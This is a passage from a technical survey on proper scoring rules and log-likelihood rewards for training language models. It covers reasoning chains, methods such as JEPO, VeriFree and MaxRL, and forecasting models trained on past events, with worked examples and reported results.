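with the sum over all answers j. Suppose two answers are equally likely, and one has one token while the other has four. The weights are 0.5 and 0.125, so the best report is 0.8 and 0.2. Its expected reward is −0.313, compared with −0.433 for the honest report. If the count includes the end token, the lengths become two and five, and the best report becomes 0.71 and 0.29.

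Training on the average log-probability per token therefore pushes a model towards short answers, but using it to choose between finished answers favours long ones. If a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.5 and a four-token answer 0.2, the averages are −0.693 and −0.402, so the longer answer scores higher although it is less likely.

Dividing by length does no harm when all the plausible answers to a question are equally long, as in a multiple-choice test answered with single letters, because the length then cancels out of the formula. If lengths differ between questions, that only changes how much each question counts towards the total. This doesn't affect a model that can give the best report on every question, but it does affect which questions a more limited model learns best.

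You can also safely add up the log scores for a whole set of reference answers and divide once by the total number of tokens, because that total doesn't depend on the model's report and so can't change which report is best. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report this pooled average alongside one that first divides each answer's log score by its own length. Suppose the one-token and four-token answers each appear once as references, so the divisor is 5. The honest report of 0.5 each has a pooled average of −0.277, which is better than the −0.367 for the report of 0.8 and 0.2.

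### Brier and spherical scores for text

The Brier and spherical scores need the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 texts of ten tokens, so nobody can compute this sum directly. Only the log score avoids the difficulty, since it is the only proper local rule. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, instead apply the other rules to one token at a time and add up the results:

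score = Σ S(q(· | question and earlier tokens), token t),

where S is the chosen rule and the dot stands for the whole distribution over the next token. At each step, the predictor forecasts one of 32,000 outcomes, so the sum of squares is easy to compute. The score is highest on average when the model gives the true probability of every token after every opening that can occur in the reference answers. Multiplying these probabilities gives the true probability of every complete text, so the total is strictly proper too.

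The sum of the tokens' Brier scores is not the same as the Brier score of the complete text. Suppose a model gives "New York" a probability of 0.2, "New Jersey" 0.2 and "Boston" 0.6, and the reference answer is "New York". Treating each place name as one outcome gives a negative Brier score of −1.04. Scoring "New" and then "York" gives −0.72 and −0.50, or −1.22 in total. The log score is −1.609 either way. So with the Brier score, tokenization can affect how imperfect models rank.

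Shao and colleagues trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with each of the three rules. The models trained with the log score learned fastest and gave the best results on all three data sets, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score. Shao and colleagues suggest that the log score's larger gradients help early in training, and note that they used settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the log score.

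Arithmetic supports the point about gradients. A model computes a number called a logit for each token and converts the logits into probabilities. If it gives all 32,000 tokens the same probability, a small increase in the right token's logit raises the log score by almost the same amount. It raises the spherical score by only 0.0056 times as much, and the Brier score by 0.00006 times as much. The rules' results ranked in the same order. The usual training software rescales gradients, which removes some of this difference, but under the Brier score a token to which the model gives a very low probability still has far less influence than other tokens.

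The other rules did better as a second stage of training. Shao and colleagues took translation models trained on the log score and finished their training with a different rule, keeping the total number of steps the same. They also replaced the log score when they fine-tuned two language models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, to follow instructions. The table shows BLEU scores, which are higher when a translation's words more closely match those of a reference translation.

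| Model and translation | Log only | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, English to German | 27.61 | 28.01 | 28.07 |
| Translation model, English to French | 41.92 | 42.50 | 42.09 |
| LLaMA-7B, English to German | 25.42 | 29.15 | 29.07 |
| LLaMA-7B, Chinese to English | 13.17 | 17.75 | 17.95 |
| LLaMA-13B, English to German | 29.35 | 29.54 | 29.82 |
| LLaMA-13B, Chinese to English | 16.27 | 19.99 | 19.59 |

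These results do not show that the models became more honest about their uncertainty. Switching the English-to-German model to the Brier or spherical score raised its BLEU score but sharply lowered its log score. BLEU grades one finished translation, and the translation software searched for a highly probable one, so a model could raise its BLEU score while giving worse probabilities to less likely wordings. The benefits also depended on the task. In a test of open-ended questions, the models tuned with the new rules were better at reasoning and extracting information, while the one tuned with the log score was better at writing and role play.

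The new rules' weak response to small probabilities also caused a problem when training models to keep a little probability on every token, which engineers often do to prevent overconfidence. In an example from Shao and colleagues with 100 tokens, the model should put 0.901 on the right token and 0.001 on each of the others. If it instead puts everything on the right token, its expected log score is minus infinity, but its expected Brier score, without the constant −1, falls only from 0.812 to 0.802, and its expected spherical score from 0.9011 to 0.9010. Shao and colleagues solved the problem by adding a log penalty for any token whose probability falls below the target minimum. With this penalty, both rules improved the average BLEU score across ten translation tasks from 33.9 to over 34.4.

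### Estimating a score from samples

Later work extends these rules to models that don't compute token probabilities. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that produces a list of numbers standing for several tokens at once, which a second network turns back into text. The model was trained with the energy score, a strictly proper rule that *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) had applied to images. The energy score is the average distance between two of the model's samples, minus twice the average distance from a sample to the reference. Without the first term, the model would do best by producing the same output every time.

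An evaluator can estimate a model's Brier score without knowing any probabilities by drawing two answers from the model. The estimate adds one point for each answer that matches the reference and subtracts one point if the two match each other. Its average is 2q(i) − Σ q(j)², where q(j) is the model's probability of answer j and i is the reference. This is the negative Brier score without the constant −1. If the model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reference is A, at least one of the two samples is A 75% of the time, which scores 1. Both are B or both are C 13% of the time, which scores −1. The average is 0.62, the same as 2 × 0.5 − 0.38.

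The Brier score of a complete text can be estimated from samples, even though its sum has too many terms to compute. But two samples of a long answer almost never match each other or the reference, so nearly every estimate is zero. Shao, Li and colleagues therefore score runs of one to four tokens and combine the results. Their measure agreed closely with the log score on ordinary language models, where its correlation with cross-entropy loss was −0.966.

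*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score to another kind of model that generates text through continuous values. Researchers have also used sampled forms of the Brier score in reinforcement learning for models that choose from a list. *Omni-JEV* (2026) tests a sampled form that draws 32 candidates at a time for a system that decides how to act in spoken conversation.

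*SanSi* (2026) uses a simpler reward, which is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to the answer it sampled. A wrong answer therefore gets a lower reward when the model gave it a higher probability, and the average update follows the gradient of the Brier score. In three training runs, calibration errors were 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary supervised training, with similar accuracy.

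A language model could compute the same reward for free text, since it can calculate the probability of any answer it writes. But a long answer would almost never match the reference word for word, and its probability would be close to zero, so the reward would also be close to zero. The log-likelihood of the reference answer still varies between attempts, even when none of the model's answers match.

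## Log-likelihood as a reward for reasoning before the answer

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and the probabilities they give to possible answers depend on what they wrote. Question sets rarely include such reasoning, so developers can't simply train a model to copy it. They usually use reinforcement learning with the accuracy reward, where the model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. This works for maths problems with short answers. No simple program can check a proof or an essay, but the log score needs only a reference answer.

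### Scoring a chain of thought

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a problem that asks for the value of c that gives the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 a radius of 1. The reference answer is 33. Suppose the model samples two chains of thought. In the first, it completes the square correctly, finds that 34 − c = 1, and then gives "33" a probability of 0.9. In the second, it makes a sign error and then gives "33" a probability of 0.1.

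The training software places the reference answer after each chain and computes its log score, so the model never has to write its own answer. The first chain receives a reward of ln 0.9, or −0.105, and the second receives ln 0.1, or −2.303. The software then adjusts the weights to make chains like the first more likely and chains like the second less likely.

Joining the reference answer to the model's reasoning is tricky in practice, because a tokenizer may split the same characters differently depending on what follows them. Joining the two at the wrong point can produce a token sequence that the model would never have written. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, end the reasoning one character before the end of the marker that opens the answer, because standard tokenizers never merge the characters on either side of that point. Kwiatkowski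 and colleagues adopted the same endpoint.

### The two parts of the gradient

For a given question, let q(z) be the probability that the model writes the chain z, and let q(a | z) be the probability it then gives to the reference answer a. The expected reward is

Σ q(z) × ln q(a | z),

where the sum runs over all possible chains. A change in the weights affects both factors in each term. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights, the product rule gives

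Σ ∇q(z) × ln q(a | z) + Σ q(z) × ∇ln q(a | z).

Since ∇q(z) equals q(z) × ∇ln q(z), both sums are averages over chains that the model samples:

gradient = average of [ln q(a | z) × ∇ln q(z) + ∇ln q(a | z)].

The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes how likely the model is to write each chain of thought, using the log-likelihood of the reference answer as the reward. The second part is supervised training, which raises the probability of the reference answer after whatever chain the model wrote. With no chain of thought, only the second part remains, and the method becomes supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers.

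In practice, the software uses each chain's reward minus the average reward of the other chains for the same question. This makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all chains add up to one. In the circle example, the good chain gets +2.197 and the bad one gets −2.197.

The second part, the supervised one, pushes hardest after the chain with the mistake. If we treat "33" as one token, a small increase in its logit raises its log-probability by 1 − q(a | z) times that increase, a factor of 0.1 after the good chain and 0.9 after the bad one. Zhou and colleagues object that pushing the model towards the reference answer after a bad chain could encourage poor reasoning. In their example, a chain concludes that there are 7 apples when the reference answer is 6, and training still pushes the model to answer 6, which teaches it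 to disregard its own reasoning.

With the probability reward, the supervised part is multiplied by q(a | z). The factor becomes 0.09 after both chains in the circle example. After a chain that gives the reference answer a probability of 0.001, it is 0.001 instead of 0.999. Zhou and colleagues prefer this because bad chains then have little influence on the answer. But some of the pressure they object to is useful for calibration. If a model often makes mistakes in its chains that it can't detect, it should keep some probability on other answers even after a chain that looks conclusive.

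Tang and colleagues found that the best weight for the supervised part depended on the task. On maths problems with short answers, a weight between 0 and 0.01 worked best, and they suspect that larger weights led the model to memorise answers regardless of the reasoning. On long proofs they needed a weight of about 1. Other researchers leave the supervised part out. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026), for example, uses the log-likelihood only to decide which chains to reinforce.

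### Chains that disagree

Suppose the model writes each of the two chains half the time. If it samples its answer, it answers "33" with probability (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, so the log score of its overall forecast is ln 0.5 = −0.693. But the reward above scores each chain separately and averages the logs, which gives (−0.105 − 2.303)/2 = −1.204, the log of 0.3. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logs can never exceed the log of the average, because the logarithm's graph bends downwards.

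The gap here is 0.511, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution the model samples chains from (0.5 and 0.5) and the distribution over chains we would infer after learning that the model had answered "33" (0.9 and 0.1). The gap is zero only if every chain gives the reference answer the same probability. If both chains had given it 0.5, the average of the logs would also have been −0.693. So if two models are right equally often, but only one has chains that give the reference answer different probabilities, that model receives the lower reward.

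This affects how a model should express uncertainty. Take the question with answers A, B and C, whose true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose every chain of thought leaves the model certain of one answer, with half of the chains concluding A, 30% B and 20% C. Across many samples, the answers match the true probabilities, and the log of the average has an expected value of −1.030, the best possible. The average of the logs is minus infinity, because each chain assigns zero probability to answers that may be correct. To do well on the average of the logs, the model has to end every chain with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

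Tang and colleagues narrow the gap by scoring a group of chains together. Their method, JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), samples n chains and uses the reward

ln [(q(a | z₁) + … + q(a | zₙ)) / n].

In the circle example, the expected group reward is −1.204 with one chain, −0.949 with two, −0.801 with four and −0.739 with eight, and it approaches −0.693 as the group grows. JEPO credits each chain with the group reward minus the same quantity calculated from the other chains. If three chains give the answer a probability of 0.9 and a fourth gives it 0.1, the fourth receives ln 0.7 − ln 0.9, or −0.25. Scored separately against the average of the others, it would receive −2.20. The penalty is smaller with the group reward because the other three chains keep the average probability high.

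Larger groups also make the gradient noisier, because each chain's reward depends on all the others. Even so, when Tang and colleagues tested groups of one to eight chains on maths problems, larger groups gave higher training accuracy for the same amount of change from the original model.

### Other rewards from the reference answer

Several methods score the reference answer after a chain of thought, but with different formulas. VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the probability reward. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *NOVER* (2025) bases its reward on perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a given question, perplexity ranks chains in the same order as the average log-probability per token. GeneralThinker uses the full log-likelihood.

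The table compares the formulas on an answer with four tokens. After one chain of thought, the model gives three tokens a probability of 0.9 and the fourth, which carries the important information, 0.01. A better chain raises the fourth token's probability to 0.1.

| Quantity | First chain | Better chain |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0073 | 0.0729 |
| Average token probability | 0.678 | 0.700 |
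| Perplexity (lower is better) | 3.42 | 1.92 |
| Log-likelihood | −4.92 | −2.62 |

The better chain makes the answer ten times as likely, which raises the log-likelihood by 2.30, as any tenfold increase would. The two rewards that use probabilities directly barely change. If the fourth token's probability had instead risen from 0.09 to 0.9, the probability reward would have risen by about 0.59. Probability rewards are therefore concentrated on questions the model can already answer fairly often.

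VeriFree's reward has the same average as the accuracy reward when only an exact match counts as correct. After the good chain in the circle example, a sampled answer would receive 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.9 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this randomness never makes the gradient estimate noisier. The incentive to concentrate all the probability on one answer remains.

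The VeriFree experiments trained three Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects and compared VeriFree with a method that used another language model to check answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the checker, the 4-billion model scored 63.5% and 63.0%, and the 8-billion model scored 67.2% and 65.9%. All the training questions had answers of fewer than seven tokens, so the probability of the reference answer was rarely too small to be useful.

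### Seven methods on maths problems

Kwiatkowski and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far in February 2026. They trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 3 billion parameters. Two of their four data sets, MATH (about 7,000 training questions) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), contain maths problems with short answers. The other two have long answers and about 50,000 examples each. One consists of proofs from the NuminaMath collection, and the other is Alpaca, a set of general instructions with sample responses.

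The seven methods were supervised fine-tuning without a chain of thought, the accuracy reward, the probability reward, the average token probability, the log-likelihood, the log-likelihood divided by the answer's length, and JEPO's group reward. The maths experiments used 32 sampled chains per question for every reinforcement learning method except JEPO, which had separate runs with four. The table shows the results for Llama on MATH, averaged over two training runs. Greedy and sampled success are the percentages of test questions the model answered correctly with greedy decoding and with sampling.

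| Method | Greedy success | Sampled success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.29 |
| Supervised, no chain of thought | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.63 |
| Accuracy reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.87 |
| Probability reward | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.14 |
| Average token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 2.95 |
| Log-likelihood | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.21 |
| Log-likelihood divided by length | 43.7% | 34.8% | 2.25 |

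With greedy decoding, the model trained on the log-likelihood reward was about as accurate as the one trained on the accuracy reward. With sampled answers, its accuracy was 6.7 percentage points lower, but it gave the reference answers far more probability. Its perplexity of 2.21 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.45, compared with 0.07 for the model trained on the accuracy reward. The supervised model had a good perplexity but rarely got the answer right, so neither perplexity nor accuracy can substitute for the other.

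We would expect this pattern, since an honest model is right less often when it samples than when it gives its top answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that the probability reward barely changes when a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 instead of 0, while the log reward changes enormously. A model trained on the log reward therefore learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer.

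The other three combinations of model and data set showed similar differences. On MATH, Qwen had a greedy success rate of 56.8% with log-likelihood and 55.9% with the accuracy reward. On DeepScaleR, the figures were 32.4% and 28.6% for Llama and 37.9% and 38.3% for Qwen. Across these three combinations, sampled success was 10 to 13 points lower with log-likelihood than with the accuracy reward, and perplexity ranged from 1.55 to 2.30, compared with 8.25 to 34.85 for the accuracy reward. With only two runs per method, small differences in greedy success mean little. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, the reported uncertainty for the accuracy reward was 2.4 points, six times its lead over log-likelihood.

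Kwiatkowski and colleagues also estimated the log of the average probability across 32 chains. The more the chains disagree, the more this pooling raises the log-probability. For Llama on MATH, pooling raised the average log-probability per token from −0.79 to −0.68 for the model trained on log-likelihood, and from −1.97 to −1.32 for the model trained on the probability reward. The probability reward does not penalise disagreement, so its chains more often led to confident but conflicting answers.

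In the runs with four chains per question, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no strong difference between JEPO and plain log-likelihood on greedy answers, and concluded that JEPO's extra complexity was not worthwhile in their setting. But in all four combinations, JEPO had higher sampled success and worse perplexity after a single chain. For Llama on MATH, sampled success was 35.9% with JEPO and 31.8% with log-likelihood, and perplexity was 3.41 and 2.30. A reward with a smaller penalty for disagreement should produce this result. When they pooled 32 chains, the two methods had nearly the same log-probabilities.

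Some earlier evidence had seemed to count against the log reward. Zhou and colleagues cite the JEPO experiments as showing that methods of this type consistently did worse than the accuracy reward. Tang and colleagues, who ran those experiments, report that with Llama 3.1 models, JEPO trailed on the training questions. On the test questions, it did about as well with the 8-billion-parameter model and slightly better with the 70-billion-parameter model. In their tests, plain log-likelihood did worse than the group reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues believe this is because Tang and colleagues measured success on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

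The difference in perplexity does appear in a much larger model. Tang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version on about 22,000 maths problems. They estimated that an automatic checker could not verify at least 40% of the reference answers. The accuracy reward improved test accuracy but not the log-likelihood of the reference answers, while JEPO improved both. This is partly because their checker accepted any equivalent expression, so the model could become more accurate by writing answers in a different form from the reference. That cannot explain the results of Kwiatkowski and colleagues, who required an exact match.

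### Long answers and disappearing chains

The choice of reward made a much larger difference on long answers. The table shows Llama's results on proofs, where all the reinforcement learning methods used four chains per question. A higher average log-probability is better. The chain lengths include formatting tokens, which are all five of the tokens in the supervised case.

| Method | Average log-probability per token | Tokens in the chain of thought |
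|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.287 | 474 |
| Supervised, no chain of thought | −1.113 | 5 |
| Probability reward | −1.286 | 470 |
| Average token probability | −1.116 | 9 |
| Log-likelihood | −1.112 | 9 |
| Log-likelihood divided by length | −1.118 | 9 |
| JEPO | −1.110 | 34 |

The model learned nothing from the probability reward. At an average of −1.1 per token, a proof of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10^−48, so a chain of thought that doubled this probability would raise the reward by only about 10^−48. The same improvement would raise the log-likelihood by 0.69. On Alpaca, the probability reward improved Qwen a little and made Llama worse, and both models did far worse than those trained on log-likelihood.

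Log-likelihood matched supervised fine-tuning almost exactly, but by then the model had nearly stopped reasoning. Its reasoning chains shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, leaving little besides formatting, so the method had in effect become supervised fine-tuning. Qwen's chains shrank from 226 tokens to about 5. On the maths problems, chains also shortened early in training with log-likelihood but later recovered.

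Kwiatkowski and colleagues have a partial explanation. They took 100 questions from each data set, sampled 1,000 chains for each question from the untrained model, and found that shorter chains tended to give the reference answer a higher log-probability. On the proofs, this was true only when they compared chains for the same question, and longer chains had a very slight advantage when they pooled all the questions. Training compares chains for the same question, so it initially rewards shorter ones. The untrained model predicted the answer best when the answer came directly after the question, perhaps because the model had little practice writing proofs after long reasoning.

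This explains why the chains began to shrink, but not why they recovered only on the maths problems. One possibility is that a useful chain for a proof takes longer to learn, because it is hard to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this does not explain why the probability reward avoids the initial shrinkage on maths problems, and that if it were the reason, forcing the model to keep longer chains should have helped. They also suggest that a model can work things out in its internal layers while it writes a long answer, but that a short answer leaves too little room for this. The earlier split of a text's log score into meaning and wording suggests another reason. Reasoning before the answer may produce the idea of a proof, but it does little to predict the writer's phrasing, on which much of the score depends.

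They tried three remedies:

- They penalised the model more strongly for moving away from its original behaviour. This kept the chains longer but lowered the log-probability of the reference answers.
- They deducted a fixed amount for every token by which a chain fell short of a minimum length, with minimums from 100 to 500 tokens. They set the deduction to roughly cancel what the model had gained by shortening its chains early in training. The result was the same as with the first remedy.
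- They first trained the model to predict reference answers placed after its own chains of thought, without training the chains themselves. Reinforcement learning then left chains of about 100 to 200 tokens, but the final log-probabilities only matched supervised fine-tuning.

### A conflicting result on proofs

Tang and colleagues had reported more encouraging results with Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, which they trained on proofs from the same collection. Models trained with JEPO gave the reference proofs in the test set a higher log-likelihood than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, both after the same number of passes through the data and at the final level each method reached.

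Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scale, since Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang and colleagues also used larger models. Reasoning before a proof may therefore help eventually, but require much more training compute than reasoning before a short answer. Nobody has isolated which of these differences mattered.

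The supervised part of the gradient was essential to JEPO's result. When Tang and colleagues removed it, the log-likelihood levelled off at a lower value. They suggest that a chain of thought for a maths problem usually contains the full solution, so the answer follows easily, whereas a chain of thought for a proof tends to be an outline, which the model still has to learn to turn into a complete proof. JEPO also did not work well on proofs when they divided the log-likelihood by the answer's length, although this made little difference in the other experiments.

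Both groups measured only the probability that the models gave to the reference proofs, and didn't test whether the models wrote more correct proofs. A model can raise that probability by learning the writers' style.

### Credit for individual steps

Piao and Park (2026) also support the finding that log-likelihood can match the accuracy reward on short answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on maths and general questions, and tested greedy answers on 11 benchmarks. On the maths and science benchmarks, log-likelihood and the accuracy reward both averaged 31.5%. On general knowledge, log-likelihood averaged 36.4% and the accuracy reward 34.6%.

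They then gave some parts of each chain more credit than others. They showed the model the reference answer, computed the probability it now gave each token of its own reasoning, and compared this with the original model's probability without the answer. Tokens that the answer made more likely received extra credit, and the others received less. They limited the adjustment so that it could not turn a reward into a penalty. The averages rose to 34.0% and 37.0%.

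Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead calculate the average log-probability of the reference answer's tokens after every step of the reasoning. A step's reward is the amount by which it raises this average above its previous maximum, or zero if it doesn't. If the average starts at −2.0 and then goes to −1.2, −1.6, −1.3 and −0.5, the four steps earn 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.7. The model therefore can't collect rewards by repeatedly lowering its confidence and restoring it.

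The total reward is the highest value reached minus the starting value, so a chain that reaches the answer and then moves away from it loses no reward. Partly for this reason, the full method also rewards correct final answers. It outperformed accuracy-based training on all eight tasks for which the researchers trained separate models, by 2.2 to 11 percentage points on the text tasks. These were single training runs, and the method also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, so the log-likelihood reward may not account for all of the improvement.

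### Taking the log of the success rate

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026) introduces MaxRL, which keeps the program that checks answers but changes what training maximises. Let p be the probability that an attempt at a question, including its chain of thought, ends in a correct answer. The accuracy reward maximises the average of p over questions, whereas MaxRL aims to maximise the average of ln p. Because ln p takes the log after averaging over chains, it has no Jensen gap. MaxRL also avoids penalising a model for its wording, since the checker can accept several forms of the same answer.

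The gradient of ln p is 1/p times the gradient of p. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time therefore counts 100 times as much as it would under the accuracy reward, and one that it answers correctly half the time counts twice as much. If each question has one fixed correct answer and the model can learn to answer them all, the two objectives have the same optimum. If the model can't learn them all, the objectives favor different trade-offs among questions.

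Training software doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Tajwar and colleagues use the expansion

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

where (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives the accuracy reward, apart from a constant. Each additional term brings the objective closer to the log. With N terms, a question's weight compared with the accuracy reward is

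[1 − (1 − p)^N] / p.

For a question with a 1% success rate, 16 terms give a weight of 14.9. The weight approaches 100 only with several hundred terms.

A simple change to the usual method achieves this. For each question, the software samples N attempts, adds up the gradients of the correct ones, and divides by the number of correct attempts instead of by N. With 16 attempts, a single correct one counts 16 times as much as usual, while eight correct ones count twice as much each. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the result is, on average, exactly the gradient of the sum with N terms. More attempts therefore reduce noise and also bring the objective itself closer to the log score. If all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that question, whereas the log-likelihood of a reference answer would still distinguish between the chains.

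The number of terms also affects whether an uncertain model has reason to be honest. If the true probabilities of A, B and C are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a model rewarded with one term does best by always answering A. With two terms, it should answer A 87.5% of the time, B 12.5% and C never. With 16, the best proportions are 50.4%, 30.1% and 19.5%, which nearly match the true probabilities.

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could also train directly on the log score for comparison. When the model started with a very low success rate, training on the accuracy reward made hardly any progress, even with 1,024 guesses per image. MaxRL with enough guesses closely followed direct training. On reasoning tasks, they report efficiency gains of up to 20 times over a standard accuracy-based method when the model makes many attempts and a perfect checker picks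 out a correct one. This test should favor a model that keeps some probability on less likely answers. The gains are therefore weaker evidence of a benefit to users who see only one answer and have no checker.

Two later papers build on the same weighting. *RL2ML* (2026) extends it to other objectives that can be estimated without bias from a limited number of attempts. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the case where every attempt is either right or wrong.

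## Training language models to forecast events

When a language model forecasts an event, the reference answer is the event's outcome rather than a text. Suppose someone asks a model in December 2025 whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire before March 1, 2026. The model reads some news, writes a chain of thought and ends with a probability such as 0.15. Under the log score, it receives ln 0.15, or −1.90, if the countries sign and ln 0.85, or −0.16, if they don't. Because the model writes its forecast as text, developers train it with reinforcement learning.

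### Past events as training data

Waiting weeks or months for each reward would make training very slow, so developers use events that have already resolved and hide everything published after the date of the forecast. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The predictor, the model being trained, receives only news from before a cutoff date. The resolver, a fixed model with access to later articles, determines whether the event happened, without being shown the forecast. All the events resolved after the predictor's knowledge cutoff, so it could not have memorised the outcomes in pretraining.

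They trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions that software generated from the news. The model made four forecasts for each question, and the update favoured those with above-average log scores. They then tested it on 500 later questions generated in the same way and 293 later questions that people had written for Metaculus. The Brier scores in this section are plain squared errors for yes-or-no questions, so lower is better. Calibration error is again the average gap between stated probability and frequency across ten bands.

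| Model | Metaculus: log score | Metaculus: Brier | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: log score | Generated: Brier | Generated: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | −0.721 | 0.247 | 0.218 | −0.717 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same, median of seven forecasts | −0.700 | 0.239 | 0.229 | −0.705 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | −0.574 | 0.179 | 0.104 | −0.598 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
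| Qwen3-235B, untrained | −0.683 | 0.211 | 0.191 | −0.714 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

After training, the model beat one about seven times its size on every measure. Before training, however, it did slightly worse on the log score than a forecaster who always says 50%, and barely better on the Brier score. Such a forecaster has a log score of −0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25. Much of the improvement may have come from correcting poor calibration, and a model that was better calibrated before training would not need that correction.

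Keeping later information from a forecasting model is difficult. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same company, describes a problem with questions of the form "Will X happen before date Y?". Such a question can resolve to yes at any time but to no only at the deadline, so all the questions that resolve early have the answer yes. The paper's test set therefore contained only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. Search engines can also misdate articles, so another model checked for news that nobody could have known at the time of the forecast.

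They also showed the model each training question only once, because on a second pass it began to memorize the outcomes. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a standard recipe offered by the training service Tinker, makes two passes over its 1,024 questions, but most of the improvement comes in the first.

### One model trained with five scoring rules

Any other strictly proper rule would have had the same best report as the log score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with five rules: the log, Brier and spherical scores and two members of the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on probabilities around 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) on those around 50%.

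Each copy was otherwise trained and tested in the same way. The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions were all about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with 7 to 90 days between forecast and deadline. Each copy received 200 updates on batches of 32 questions, with eight forecasts per question. The researchers then sampled and scored five forecasts for each test question.

| Training reward | Log score | Brier | Calibration error | Ranking (AUC) | Average output in tokens |
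|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

The AUC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so it measures how well a model ranks events, regardless of its calibration. For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, and forecasting 28.5% every time would have given a log score of −0.598 and a Brier score of 0.204.

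Training with any of the five rules improved the model on all four measures of forecasting. The log-trained model's Brier score was 0.0207 better than the untrained model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0116 to 0.0304. The log-trained and Brier-trained models differed by only 0.0005.

In the first two rows, the model trained on each rule also scored best on it, but this was not true of the other three rules. The Brier-trained model had the best spherical score, the log-trained model had the best Beta(2,8) score, and the Beta(8,8)-trained model had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five. The rankings also depended on how many forecasts per question the researchers counted. With one instead of five, the Beta(2,8)-trained model had the best log score, Brier score and calibration error.

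Beta(8,8) probably did badly because it puts so little weight on low probabilities. Its weight at 10% is about 1/1,300 of its weight at 50%, so it gives a model almost no reason to distinguish 5% from 15%. Most of the events in the data didn't happen, so many good forecasts are in this low range.

### Bias, information and noise

Two models with almost the same Brier score can make different kinds of mistakes. To tell these mistakes apart, Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model, published by Satopää and others in 2021, that separates bias, information and noise. Bias means that forecasts are too high or too low overall. Information is variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. The table shows how much each component contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier score. A negative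 number means the component got worse.

| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

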